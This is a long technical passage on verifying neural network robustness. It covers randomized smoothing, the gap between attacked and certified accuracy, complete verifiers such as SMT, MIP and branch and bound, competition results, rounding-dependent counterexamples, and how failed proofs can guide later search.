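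1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Run it on 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label comes up.
3. From the count, compute a number p that the label's true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is at least one half, certify the label within a radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula works because moving the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noise by d, which can't reduce a label's share from p to below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The label therefore keeps its majority as long as d is less than R. Distance is measured in a straight line across all the colour values.

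If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies get the label, p is about 0.987 and the certified radius is about 0.55. Even if all 10,000 get it, the radius is only about 0.80, because 10,000 samples can't show that the true share is exactly 100%.

An abstention means that the sample didn't establish a majority. With 10,000 copies, a label needs about 51.5% of the votes. If its true share is 51% and the sample matches that exactly, the procedure abstains. With 100,000 copies and the same 51%, it would issue a certificate for the same image and network, but only for a radius of about 0.003.

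More samples don't always help. If one label gets 40% of the votes and no other gets more than 10%, the winner is clear, but this procedure will always abstain because the winner's share is below one half. A sharper version of the formula, which also uses the runner-up's share, would certify a radius of about 0.13.

The method draws its noise at random and never searches for a harmful change, so an untouched photograph will also cause an abstention if it is ambiguous to the network. An abstention therefore doesn't show that somebody has tampered with the image, and the noisy copies that got other labels don't count as counterexamples.

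The noisy copies are also far outside the region in question. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise of 0.25 on each one moves it a total distance of about 14. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* measures robustness at a radius of 0.25, which is about 55 times smaller. A single noisy copy also can't show that the smoothed classifier is wrong, because that classifier's answer is a vote over thousands of copies.

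According to *Soundness and Completeness*, the certificates are weaker than those from intervals or CROWN in two ways. Each one has a small chance of being wrong, here up to 0.1%. Each also covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, so a network deployed without the noise and the voting has no certificate.

### How many inputs have neither a proof nor a counterexample

We can measure the size of this undecided group by running a strong attack and a verifier on the same network and test images. **Attacked accuracy** is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. **Certified accuracy** is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust. A sound verifier never certifies an image that an attack can break, so certified accuracy can't exceed attacked accuracy. The difference between them is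 the share of images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports both figures for networks certified with CROWN alone. Mao et al. and Melis et al. report them for verifiers that also split the problem into cases. The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages of the test images.

| Training | Verifier | Allowed change | Correct, no attack | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Neither | Source |
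| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks only | with splitting | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 | Mao and colleagues |
| Attacks and intervals (MTL-IBP) | CROWN alone | 2/255 | 80.04 | 68.76 | 50.09 | 18.67 | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
| Attacks and intervals (MTL-IBP) | with splitting | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 | Mao and colleagues |
| Attacks and intervals, guided by a second network (AD-CERT) | with splitting | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 | Melis and colleagues |
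| Intervals only | with splitting | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 | Mao and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | with splitting | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 | Melis and colleagues |

The network in the first row withstands attack on more images than any other in the table, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. The "about 0" is a rough estimate, because Mao and colleagues tried only the first ten images, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. Ten failures out of ten would not be surprising even if the true share were as high as 25%. Even at 25%, nearly half of all the test images would be undecided.

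The second row shows that a CROWN refusal is weak evidence about a particular image. CROWN refused to certify about 30% of the test images even though the network classified them correctly. The attack found counterexamples for 38% of those refusals, compared with 14% of all correctly classified images, so a refusal makes a violation more likely. But the attack found nothing for the other 62% of refusals, and treating every refusal as a fault would mean pursuing many faults that nobody has shown to exist.

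Many refusals occur when no failing input exists. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) tests three verifiers of increasing strength on one MTL-IBP network, again with changes of 2/255. Intervals alone certified none of the 10,000 test images, CROWN with intervals certified 51.35%, and splitting certified 63.24%. So at least 6,324 of the images that intervals alone refused were safe, as were at least 1,189 of those that CROWN with intervals refused.

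The gap depends on the training as much as on the verifier. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of two errors, one measured on attacked images and the other computed from interval bounds. For changes of 2/255, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* gives the interval error a weight of 0.004, and intervals alone then certify no images. For 8/255 the weight is 0.5, and intervals alone certify 34.64% of the images, which splitting raises to 35.44%. Training for 8/255 also lowers accuracy on ordinary test images to 53%, compared with the 91% that Mao and colleagues got from a network of the same design with ordinary training.

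These results are probably a little optimistic, because researchers usually tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

The gap between the field's best accuracy under attack and its best certified accuracy is much larger, but it doesn't measure undecided images, because the two figures come from different networks. For changes of 8/255, networks trained against attacks keep up to 64% accuracy under attack in *VanillaBench* (2026), while the best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is SortNet's 40.39%. Choosing a network means deciding between resisting known attacks on more images and having proofs of robustness on fewer images.

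## Verifiers that decide either way, and what their counterexamples are worth

The methods in the previous section don't produce a failing input because they never run the network. An engineer who needs one could instead use a complete verifier, which returns a certificate when the specification holds and a counterexample when it doesn't. Ladner and colleagues report that twelve of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition produced valid counterexamples. The developer of the thirteenth, Agate, reports that a last-minute bug invalidated the ones it found.

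This objection is a good one, because "can only prove" describes methods such as CROWN but not the tools that people build around them. It is less useful to the engineer than it seems, though, because an ordinary attack could have found most of these counterexamples without a verifier.

### Working through the on/off cases

Complete methods for ReLU networks all extend the approach used in the four-row table for the two-input network, which was to solve one linear problem for each on/off combination. They differ in how they avoid trying every combination.

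**SMT solving** (satisfiability modulo theories) treats verification as a logic puzzle that includes arithmetic. The solver takes the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the requirement that the margin be negative, and looks for numbers that satisfy all of them at once:

1. Pick a ReLU whose state is open and guess that it is on (or off).
2. Check by linear programming whether any solution is consistent with the guesses so far.
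3. If there is none, work out which guesses conflict, record that combination so that the search never repeats it, and go back to change one of them.
4. If every ReLU has a state and a solution remains, read the failing input off it. If no guesses remain, the specification holds.

NeuralSAT works this way. Network A from the previous section shows why the search can be short. Its output is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.8, with x between −1 and 1, and the solver searches for an x that makes this negative. If ReLU(x) is on, the output is 0.2 + ReLU(−x), which is positive whether ReLU(−x) is on or off. If ReLU(x) is off, x is at most 0, so ReLU(−x) equals −x and the output is 0.2. No guesses remain, so network A is safe. On network B, whose output is ReLU(x + 1) − 0.3, the same search finds a counterexample, such as x = −1. The solver can therefore distinguish these two networks, although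 the triangle relaxation gave them the same bound.

**Mixed-integer programming** (MIP) gives each ReLU a switch a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For y = ReLU(v), with v between a negative l and a positive u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ua, and y ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces y = v, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. The solver minimises the margin under these constraints, so it finds the true smallest margin and an input that attains it. If the minimum is negative, that input is the worst counterexample.

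If the switch may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. At the triangle's spurious worst point on network A, the switch for ReLU(x) is ½, which is impossible for a real unit. A MIP solver typically starts from this relaxed problem, picks a switch with a fractional value, and solves again with that switch fixed at 0 and then at 1. This takes a lot of computation, and α,β-CROWN uses MIP only on smaller networks.

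**Branch and bound** applies the same idea with cheaper bounds. The leading tools in the last two competitions combine it with fast linear bounds of the CROWN type, which they compute on graphics processors:

1. Bound the margin over all the allowed inputs. If the bound is zero or more, the specification holds.
2. Otherwise split the problem in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other.
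3. Bound each half, and discard any half whose bound is zero or more.
4. Keep splitting what remains. Stop when nothing remains (a certificate), when a run of the network gives a negative margin (a counterexample), or when time runs out (a refusal).

For network A, one cut at x = 0 is enough to verify the specification. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so the output is (x + 1) − x − 0.8 = 0.2. On the right half, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the output is again 0.2. No ReLU changes state within either half, so the linear bounds are exact and both halves pass.

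Plain intervals still fail after this cut, with a bound of −0.8 on each half. On a piece of width w that doesn't cross zero, they give a bound of 0.2 − w, so they need ten pieces of width 0.2 to certify the network. Looser bounds therefore require more splits, and the number grows steeply with the number of inputs. Ten pieces per input would mean 100 pieces for two inputs and 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Cutting up the input range is impractical for an image with thousands of values, so PyRAT cuts inputs on small problems and splits on ReLUs in larger networks.

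The choice of split can also determine whether the method is complete. If we change the constant in network A from 0.8 to 1, the output is exactly 0 everywhere and the specification still holds. But interval arithmetic gives a bound of −w on a piece of width w, which is negative however small the piece is, so splitting the input range would go on forever. Splitting on the ReLUs, with linear bounds, finishes because a network has only finitely many on/off combinations, and the bound is exact once every unit's state is fixed.

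### How often the best tools decide

The competition's penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, because a tool that guesses must be correct about 94% of the time to score as well as one that answers "unknown". When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept the violation only if the run confirms it.

The table covers the regular track, which contains the problems that at least half of the teams voted to include.

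| Year | Tool | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 2,699 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 124 (4.6%) |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 (6.2%) |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 3,373 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 (7.9%) |
| 2026 | SuperSimple | 3,373 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 (54.0%) |

The organisers also counted one of α,β-CROWN's 2026 answers and 14 of SuperSimple's as wrong. They found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write the program.

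The share of undecided problems rose between the two years, but the problems also changed. The 2026 track added 200 problems about vision transformers, which are hard to verify, and 60 about image classifiers trained to be certifiable. The designer of those 60 deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide within 1,000 seconds.

The overall rates also obscure how much the results vary between sets of problems. All 124 problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided in 2025 concerned image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, it proved 100 problems, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 undecided after 100 seconds each. It decided every problem in twelve of the sixteen sets, including safeNLP, which made up 40% of the track. Without safeNLP, the undecided share in 2025 would have been 7.7%. An engineer can reasonably expect a decision for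 a small control network but not for a large image classifier.

### Where the counterexamples come from

Branch and bound can produce counterexamples by itself, but a gradient attack takes so much less computation that it makes sense to try one first. NNV does this, and so does SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool from RWTH Aachen University that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting.

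SuperSimple is a useful baseline because its proof methods cannot return a counterexample, so all 1,007 of its counterexamples came from its attack. That is 85% of α,β-CROWN's total on the same track, while its 544 proofs are only 27% of α,β-CROWN's. α,β-CROWN, a far more elaborate tool, produced 1,438 more proofs and 175 more counterexamples. So most of what a complete verifier adds to a simple attack is valuable proof that networks are safe, rather than more failing inputs.

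The vision transformer problems are a stricter test because their designers dropped every image on which PGD found a violation in 1,000 restarts and every image that a basic CROWN-like method could easily certify. In the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 problems and left 75 undecided. It found no counterexamples, and neither did PyRAT or NeuralSAT, so none of these verifiers supplied a failing input that PGD had missed. The 75 undecided problems may contain no violations, or all three tools may have missed violations there.

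Verifiers do better on other problem sets. In one, networks predict how to run an electrical grid, and the designers chose the allowed input changes so that a simple PGD search would find no violation. α,β-CROWN still found five violations among the 69 problems. But SobolBox, which only samples and refines, found three, so a different search can be enough where PGD fails.

The best evidence for complete methods comes from artificial networks. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles translated into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution, which appears as a violation. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA decided all 100, whereas SobolBox found ten of the 50 violations and NNV found 16. α,β-CROWN's perfect score on that year's SoundnessBench problems is further evidence, although the tool's developers designed those problems. Both sets contain violations at isolated points, where gradients give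 little guidance and systematic case splitting should do well. Nobody has shown how common such violations are in networks trained for ordinary purposes.

How to interpret a verifier's failure to prove a specification also depends on whether it attacked the network first. When CROWN alone fails to find a proof, there may be a violation that ten seconds of PGD would find. An undetected violation is less likely when the tool runs an attack before attempting a proof, as NNV does.

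### Complete in principle, undecided in practice

PyRAT's developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches an answer "given enough time". The restriction to ReLU matters because the softmax layers in a transformer have no on/off states to enumerate. The time matters too, because a verifier that had to try even a tiny fraction of an ACAS Xu network's on/off combinations would never finish in practice. Completeness guarantees that splitting will eventually produce an answer, but we can't usefully estimate from it how long that will take.

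Measuring this gap properly requires problems whose answers are known beforehand. Troxell and colleagues point out that the competition counts a problem as safe when no tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore earns full points unless another tool finds the violation. Their VeriStress-GT set avoids this difficulty because its 225 problems are provably safe.

One family of problems in VeriStress-GT scales up the difficulty in network A. It uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one unit in each pair must be on. A relaxation that treats the units separately allows both to be off, and the error grows with the number of pairs. PyRAT proved all 14 of these problems, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. A complete verifier can therefore get stuck on the same lost dependency that makes the triangle relaxation fail,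 because it has to split every pair into cases.

For another family of problems, Troxell and colleagues used MIP to compute the exact distance from an image to its nearest violation, then set the neighbourhood slightly smaller than that distance. NeuralSAT proved 27 of these 31 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 19. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, is therefore not the best tool for every problem, so after a timeout it is worth trying a second verifier before concluding anything about the network.

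No VeriStress-GT problem has a genuine counterexample. A verifier that times out on one leaves its user with neither a proof nor a failing input, as CROWN alone does when it cannot prove a property.

Tools that check a network's program code decide far fewer problems. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers normally used to find bugs in ordinary programs. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues knew the correct answer to each problem because they had built the program to be safe or unsafe, or had tested it exhaustively.

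On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the remaining 86% or so. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues suspected that the tools did poorly partly because they lacked code for mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying it barely helped. Manino and colleagues used the settings the tools' developers had chosen for a 2024 competition, so newer versions may do better. Most of the tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

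These software verifiers are also supposed to return a counterexample when they find a violation, but this is of little use because they usually reach no verdict.

### Counterexamples that depend on rounding

Checking the code matters because most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, whereas a computer stores each number to limited precision and rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues illustrate the effect with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In the usual 32-bit format, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, gives 0.93749994. The program therefore violates the specification that the output never decreases, even though the mathematical function satisfies it.

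Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits. Two processors, or two versions of the same software, may add a layer's terms in different orders. If the margin at some input is within rounding error of zero, it can come out negative on one machine and positive on another. Such cases first came up in the 2025 competition, so Kaulen and colleagues scored it under both a strict and a tolerant rule.

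NNV took first place on CIFAR-100 under the strict rule, with 190 proofs out of 200 problems. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers rejected 19 of those proofs, and NNV's score on that set fell to zero. α,β-CROWN had received full points under the strict rule for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 problems, so on at least 19 problems NNV got credit for proving the specification and α,β-CROWN for refuting it. Rounding may not fully explain these contradictions, because NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

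A tolerance creates its own difficulty, which Ladner and colleagues describe. If the organisers accept inputs slightly outside the allowed set, or outputs that only nearly break the specification, they are judging a different problem from the one the other tools proved. For 2026 they therefore changed the rules:

- The reported input must lie exactly within the allowed set.
- The organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment.
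- If the output breaks the specification exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof.
- If it only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

This makes the scoring reproducible. It can't determine which answer is right in a borderline case, because the fixed environment rounds as well.

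An engineer can usefully test a counterexample by running it on the hardware and software that will be in service. If it fails there, the deployed system has a real fault, regardless of the result in exact arithmetic. If it passes, the network still has almost no room for error at that input, so it is sensible to require a margin slightly above zero and verify again. Replaying counterexamples also catches ordinary software bugs. The organisers counted 955 of Agate's answers in 2026 as wrong, and its developer blames this at least partly on the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

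Certificates have the same weakness. Manino and colleagues warn that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs about idealised networks. Some verifiers account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. Verifiers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to rounding. Using problems with known violations, Troxell and colleagues found that a popular verifier mishandled specifications containing "or" and issued false proofs. Its developers have since fixed the error.

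### Counterexamples that nobody would call faults

A counterexample can violate the specification every time it is replayed and still not be a fault in any useful sense. In ACAS Xu, the violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, and Katz and colleagues could recognise this because each failing input described an encounter between two aircraft. Counterexamples to other specifications are much harder to judge.

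The safeNLP networks classify sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Their input is a list of 30 numbers that a language model computes from the sentence. To build a specification, the designers took one sentence, generated misspelled and reworded versions of it, converted them all to numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The network must give the right class everywhere in the box, but most points in the box correspond to no sentence that anybody would write. A counterexample is one of the points in the box, and a person can't tell from its 30 numbers whether any real sentence would trigger the error.

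MetaRoom, a set of problems about recognising indoor objects, has a similar gap. Its designers wanted to know whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The real images form a one-dimensional family, with one image for each camera position. The specification instead takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and allows every combination of values in between. These combinations form a box with 5,376 dimensions, and a failing image inside it may be one that no camera position could produce.

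If a specification allows inputs that can't occur in practice, a certificate still covers all the real ones, but a counterexample may be one of the unreal inputs. A relaxation has a similar effect, but here the excess is in the specification, so running the network can't expose it. Somebody has to look for a real sentence or camera position close to the failing input.

Some competition problems were not designed to describe faults. In one set, the verifier must decide whether the single output of a two-input network stays on one side of a randomly chosen number. This set, safeNLP, the logic puzzles and SoundnessBench together account for 764 of α,β-CROWN's 1,082 counterexamples in 2025. These problems are good for comparing tools, but the total is weak evidence of how often verifiers find faults that an engineer would want to repair.

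## What can be learned from a proof that did not go through

A verifier that returns "unknown" has usually computed a bound on the margin and often found a candidate input where that bound is lowest. If it split the problem, it also has a list of the pieces it has already proved safe. Verifiers report little of this to users. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out that verifiers also normally solve each query from scratch, discarding what they derived on earlier ones.

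Some of the information from a failed proof attempt proves a weaker property than the specification, and some only suggests where to look next. An engineer needs to know which kind they have before acting on it.

### How far the proof fell short

If a verifier reports a bound of −0.3, no allowed input has a margin below −0.3. This certifies a weaker specification, which is useful when someone can interpret the output. Property 1 of ACAS Xu limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500. A bound of −20 would prove that the score never exceeds 1,520, and an engineer could decide whether the extra 20 matters. The bound is less helpful for an image classifier, where any negative margin means a wrong label.

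The bound doesn't measure how unsafe the network is, since the triangle relaxation gives −0.3 for both the safe network A and the faulty network B. The bound also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying a classifier's scores by ten changes none of its labels but turns a bound of −0.3 into −3.

An engineer can also measure how far the allowed set has to shrink before the proof succeeds. For local robustness, the usual method is a binary search over the size of the neighbourhood. Each proof raises the largest size known to be safe, and each counterexample lowers the smallest size known to fail. The network is guaranteed to be safe up to the certified size, but that size is no better than the bound as a safety score. Around x = 0, the triangle relaxation certifies network A for changes of up to 0.4 and network B for changes of up to 0.7, even though A is safe for changes of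 up to 1 and B fails just beyond 0.7.

Comparing bounds makes more sense within one network and one method. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the bound as imprecise but correlated with the true margin. When a verifier splits a problem into parts, they expect a violation to be most likely in the part with the lowest bound.

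### Running the network on the worst point

CROWN's last step sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the lowest value, so it produces a candidate counterexample without extra work. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, run the real network on this candidate.

The candidate for network B, x = −1, is a genuine counterexample, but the candidates for network A from CROWN and the triangle relaxation are all spurious.

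This weakens the third step of the pessimistic argument, that a failed proof yields no failing input. CROWN doesn't return one, but a single extra run sometimes does.

A genuine counterexample proves that the network violates its specification, but a spurious one shows only that the network behaves correctly at that one point. Suppose a network C has the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1, again for x between −1 and 1. The output equals |x| − 0.1, so the network fails for every x between −0.1 and 0.1. If CROWN uses the same slope for both units, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.1, which is the true smallest margin. But every input then ties for the worst point, and Li and colleagues' rule picks the bottom of the range, x = −1, where the margin is 0.9. The result is classed as a false alarm, although the network is faulty and the bound is exact. The rule misses the violation because it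 tests only corners of the allowed box, and the violation is in the middle.

### Using a spurious counterexample to tighten the proof

A spurious counterexample does say something definite about the relaxation, because it marks a point where the approximation is too loose for the proof. **Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement** (CEGAR) exploits this:

1. Compute a bound from the relaxation. If it is zero or more, stop with a certificate.
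2. Otherwise, take the relaxation's worst point and run the real network on it. If the network fails there, stop with a counterexample.
3. If the network passes, find the approximations that made the point look bad.
4. Make those approximations more exact, and start again.

On network A, ReLU(x) is the only unit that the triangle relaxation gets wrong at its worst point, so splitting on that unit completes the proof.

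Methods differ in what they refine. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts with every uncertain unit relaxed. It then switches to an exact encoding only for units whose values at the candidate point contradict the real ReLU function. If the partly exact problem has no solution, that part of the problem is safe, and the remaining units can stay approximate. The verifier CORA can instead refine the network's structure. As *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, CORA replaces the network with a smaller one that allows every behavior of the original, then enlarges the replacement if its counterexample is spurious.

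Li and colleagues use the spurious point to choose the next ReLU to split in branch and bound. They score each unit by multiplying its weight in the relaxation by how far the upper line is above the real ReLU at that point. Suppose one unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at the spurious point, while another's ranges from −4 to 4 and is 0 there. The first has the wider range, but its upper line is 1 too high at that point, compared with 2 for the second. If the weights are equal, splitting the second unit removes twice as much error there.

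They ignore units for which the relaxation uses the lower line, because α-CROWN can already improve that line by tuning its slope.

This rule gives no guidance for Network A, because the upper line touches the ReLU at both corner points, x = −1 and x = 1, so every unit scores zero. This is less of a problem with many inputs, since a corner of the input box usually puts a hidden unit somewhere inside its range.

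The results on image classifiers were mixed. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, the new rule cut the average number of branches from 1,699 with BaBSR, a standard rule, to 8. On a wide network, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884, although the median fell from 5 to 4. A few very hard problems dominate these averages.

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the score mattered. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the allowed set instead of at the spurious point raised the average number of branches from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one. Weighting the units by their effect on the real network instead of on the relaxation raised the deep network's average much more, to 310,939. So the spurious point helps repair the proof, but this is poor evidence that it identifies units worth repairing in the network.

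### What an unfinished search has already proved

Branch and bound gives firmer information, even if it runs out of time. Every piece with a bound of zero or more is safe, regardless of the results on other pieces. On network B, splitting the range at x = 0 and x = −0.5 proves that the network is safe on three quarters of it, so any violation must lie between −1 and −0.5.

When the tool splits on ReLUs, each piece is a combination of on/off states, which is harder to picture than an interval. It is still easy to check whether a particular input belongs to a proved piece by running the network on it and noting which units are on.

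Suppose a solver working on network A rules out a violation with ReLU(x) on and then stops. It returns "unknown", but it has proved that the network is safe for every x from 0 to 1. Elsaleh and colleagues store such results as **learned conflicts**, which are combinations of on/off states in which the verifier has proved that no violation can occur.

A conflict remains valid for a new query on the same network if the new query allows no extra inputs and forbids no extra outputs. A conflict learned for a neighbourhood of size 0.05 therefore holds for size 0.03, but it may not hold for 0.08. Elsaleh and colleagues added this kind of reuse to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

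- To find the largest safe neighbourhood of a handwritten digit, Marabou needed 233.5 seconds on average instead of 315.6, a speed-up of 1.35 times. It finished 185 of 1,000 digits, up from 160.
- The second task came from a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query timed out, the procedure cut its input region in half and passed on the conflicts. The average time over 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times.
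- The third was to find a small set of traffic-sign pixels that fixes the network's answer. Reuse barely changed the final size, which averaged 844 pixels instead of 849.

The docking result is the most relevant here, because the timed-out attempts themselves made the later ones faster.

Learned conflicts are no longer valid once a repair changes the network's weights. A record of the search can still guide verification of the new network, as long as the tool checks that network afresh. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the branch-and-bound record of one network to decide which pieces of a slightly altered network to examine first. They tested their tool, Olive, on 1,445 problems with networks altered by methods such as removing weights or storing them less precisely. Olive was clearly faster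 than the earlier method Ivan when the altered network had a violation, and about as fast when it had none.

### Searching the most suspicious pieces first

A basic branch-and-bound search examines pieces in the order it created them. Fukuda and colleagues instead rank the undecided pieces by how likely they seem to contain a counterexample. The score for a piece is

λ × (splits so far ÷ number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ) × (bound ÷ lowest bound),

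where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. A very negative bound raises the score. So does a large number of splits, because fewer approximations then remain to explain why the bound is still negative.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the tool ABONN decided 106 of 115 problems within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 27 for the same search in the basic order. On two smaller networks for handwritten digits, it decided slightly fewer problems than the basic search.

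A successor called Oliva uses a similar score. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tested it on 690 problems. The version that always picks the highest-ranked branch decided 539, while a basic search with the same bounds and splitting rule decided 276. Its largest speed-up was about 80 times, but the median was only 2.2. Most of the gain came on problems with a violation, as you would expect if the bounds carry information about where violations are. When the specification holds, the tool has to verify every piece, so the order matters much less.

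*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later showed how computationally demanding this kind of search can be, in a comparison of Oliva, α,β-CROWN and the paper's own tool, BMiner, on 500 problems.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner (gradient version) | 373 | 12 | 115 |

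Oliva found over six times as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved that the specification held in 80 fewer problems. In its developers' test, Oliva had decided 539 problems to α,β-CROWN's 307. The teams that ran the two tests overlap and used the same architectures, so the choice of problems may explain much of the difference between the results. Both tests also ran on ordinary processors, which probably handicaps α,β-CROWN because its design relies on graphics processors. The safer conclusion is that Oliva's suspicion-guided search is good at finding violations. An engineer who needs a failing input could run Oliva on problems that another verifier left undecided.

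BMiner uses the bounds to estimate how many more splits a proof needs. As a tool adds splits along one branch, the bound usually rises until it reaches zero, which proves that piece. When Ren and colleagues checked this on α,β-CROWN, the bound never fell along at least 97% of branches for four networks, and along 72% for the fifth. BMiner therefore extrapolates from the rise so far. If the bound rises from −2 to −1.5 after ten splits, it should reach zero after about 40 in total, so the tool jumps ahead to that depth and then adjusts the estimate. This saved 17% to 29% of α,β-CROWN's time on average, depending on the network, though the worst case took 17% longer.

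The same trend could help a person decide whether to allow more time. A steadily rising bound suggests that the proof will finish. But if a piece contains an input with a margin of −0.3, its bound can never rise above −0.3. A bound that levels off below zero is therefore a good reason to attack that piece, although badly chosen splits can also cause this.

### Mapping everything that fails

A single counterexample doesn't show how far a fault extends. For the small two-input network with a limit of 5, we can work out the whole failing region from the on/off cases. It consists of two triangles that share an edge. One has corners at (1, −1), (1, −½) and (⅚, −⅚), and the other at (1, −1), (⅔, −1) and (⅚, −⅚).

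Exact reachability follows sets of inputs through the network layer by layer. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses it to compute every unsafe input region of a network, and saves time by discarding sets that a quick over-approximation shows to be safe.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, mapped where eight aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 270 ReLUs, fail their safety specification. The networks recommend climbing or descending, and the test covered intruders in level flight. Mosaic, the paper's method, expands each counterexample into the surrounding region where the network is linear, and continues until it has listed every such region that contains a counterexample.

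Two of the eight networks were safe. For each of the other six, Mosaic listed between 5,259 and 49,428 failing regions, taking between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. It found the first counterexample within two minutes to an hour and a half, so it spent most of the time finding the remaining regions. One of the two safe networks would have looked faulty without an exact final check, because approximating the curved boundaries in its specification had created spurious failing regions.

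These counts don't measure the number of faults. The small network has one failing corner, but it counts as two regions because a ReLU changes state in the middle. The map does provide a complete list of places to fix or to hand over to a backup controller, but only for small networks. Teuber and colleagues describe 270 ReLUs as about the limit for guarantees over a network's full input range.

**Preimage approximation** gives up exactness to handle larger networks. The preimage is the set of allowed inputs on which the network meets the specification. CROWN's linear function never exceeds the margin, so any allowed input where that function is zero or more is in the preimage. This can prove part of the allowed set safe even when the overall bound is negative.

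The relaxation with the best bound doesn't always prove the most inputs safe, as Network A shows. With a slope of ½, CROWN gets its best bound, −0.3, but its linear function equals −0.3 everywhere and so proves no input safe. With a slope of 0, the bound drops to −0.8, but the function becomes −0.3 + 0.5x, which proves every x from 0.6 upwards safe. A slope of 1 proves every x up to −0.6 safe. Together, these two relaxations with worse bounds cover 40% of the range. *PREMAP* (2024) therefore aims to minimise the volume of inputs left uncovered, whereas ordinary verification concentrates on the worst point.

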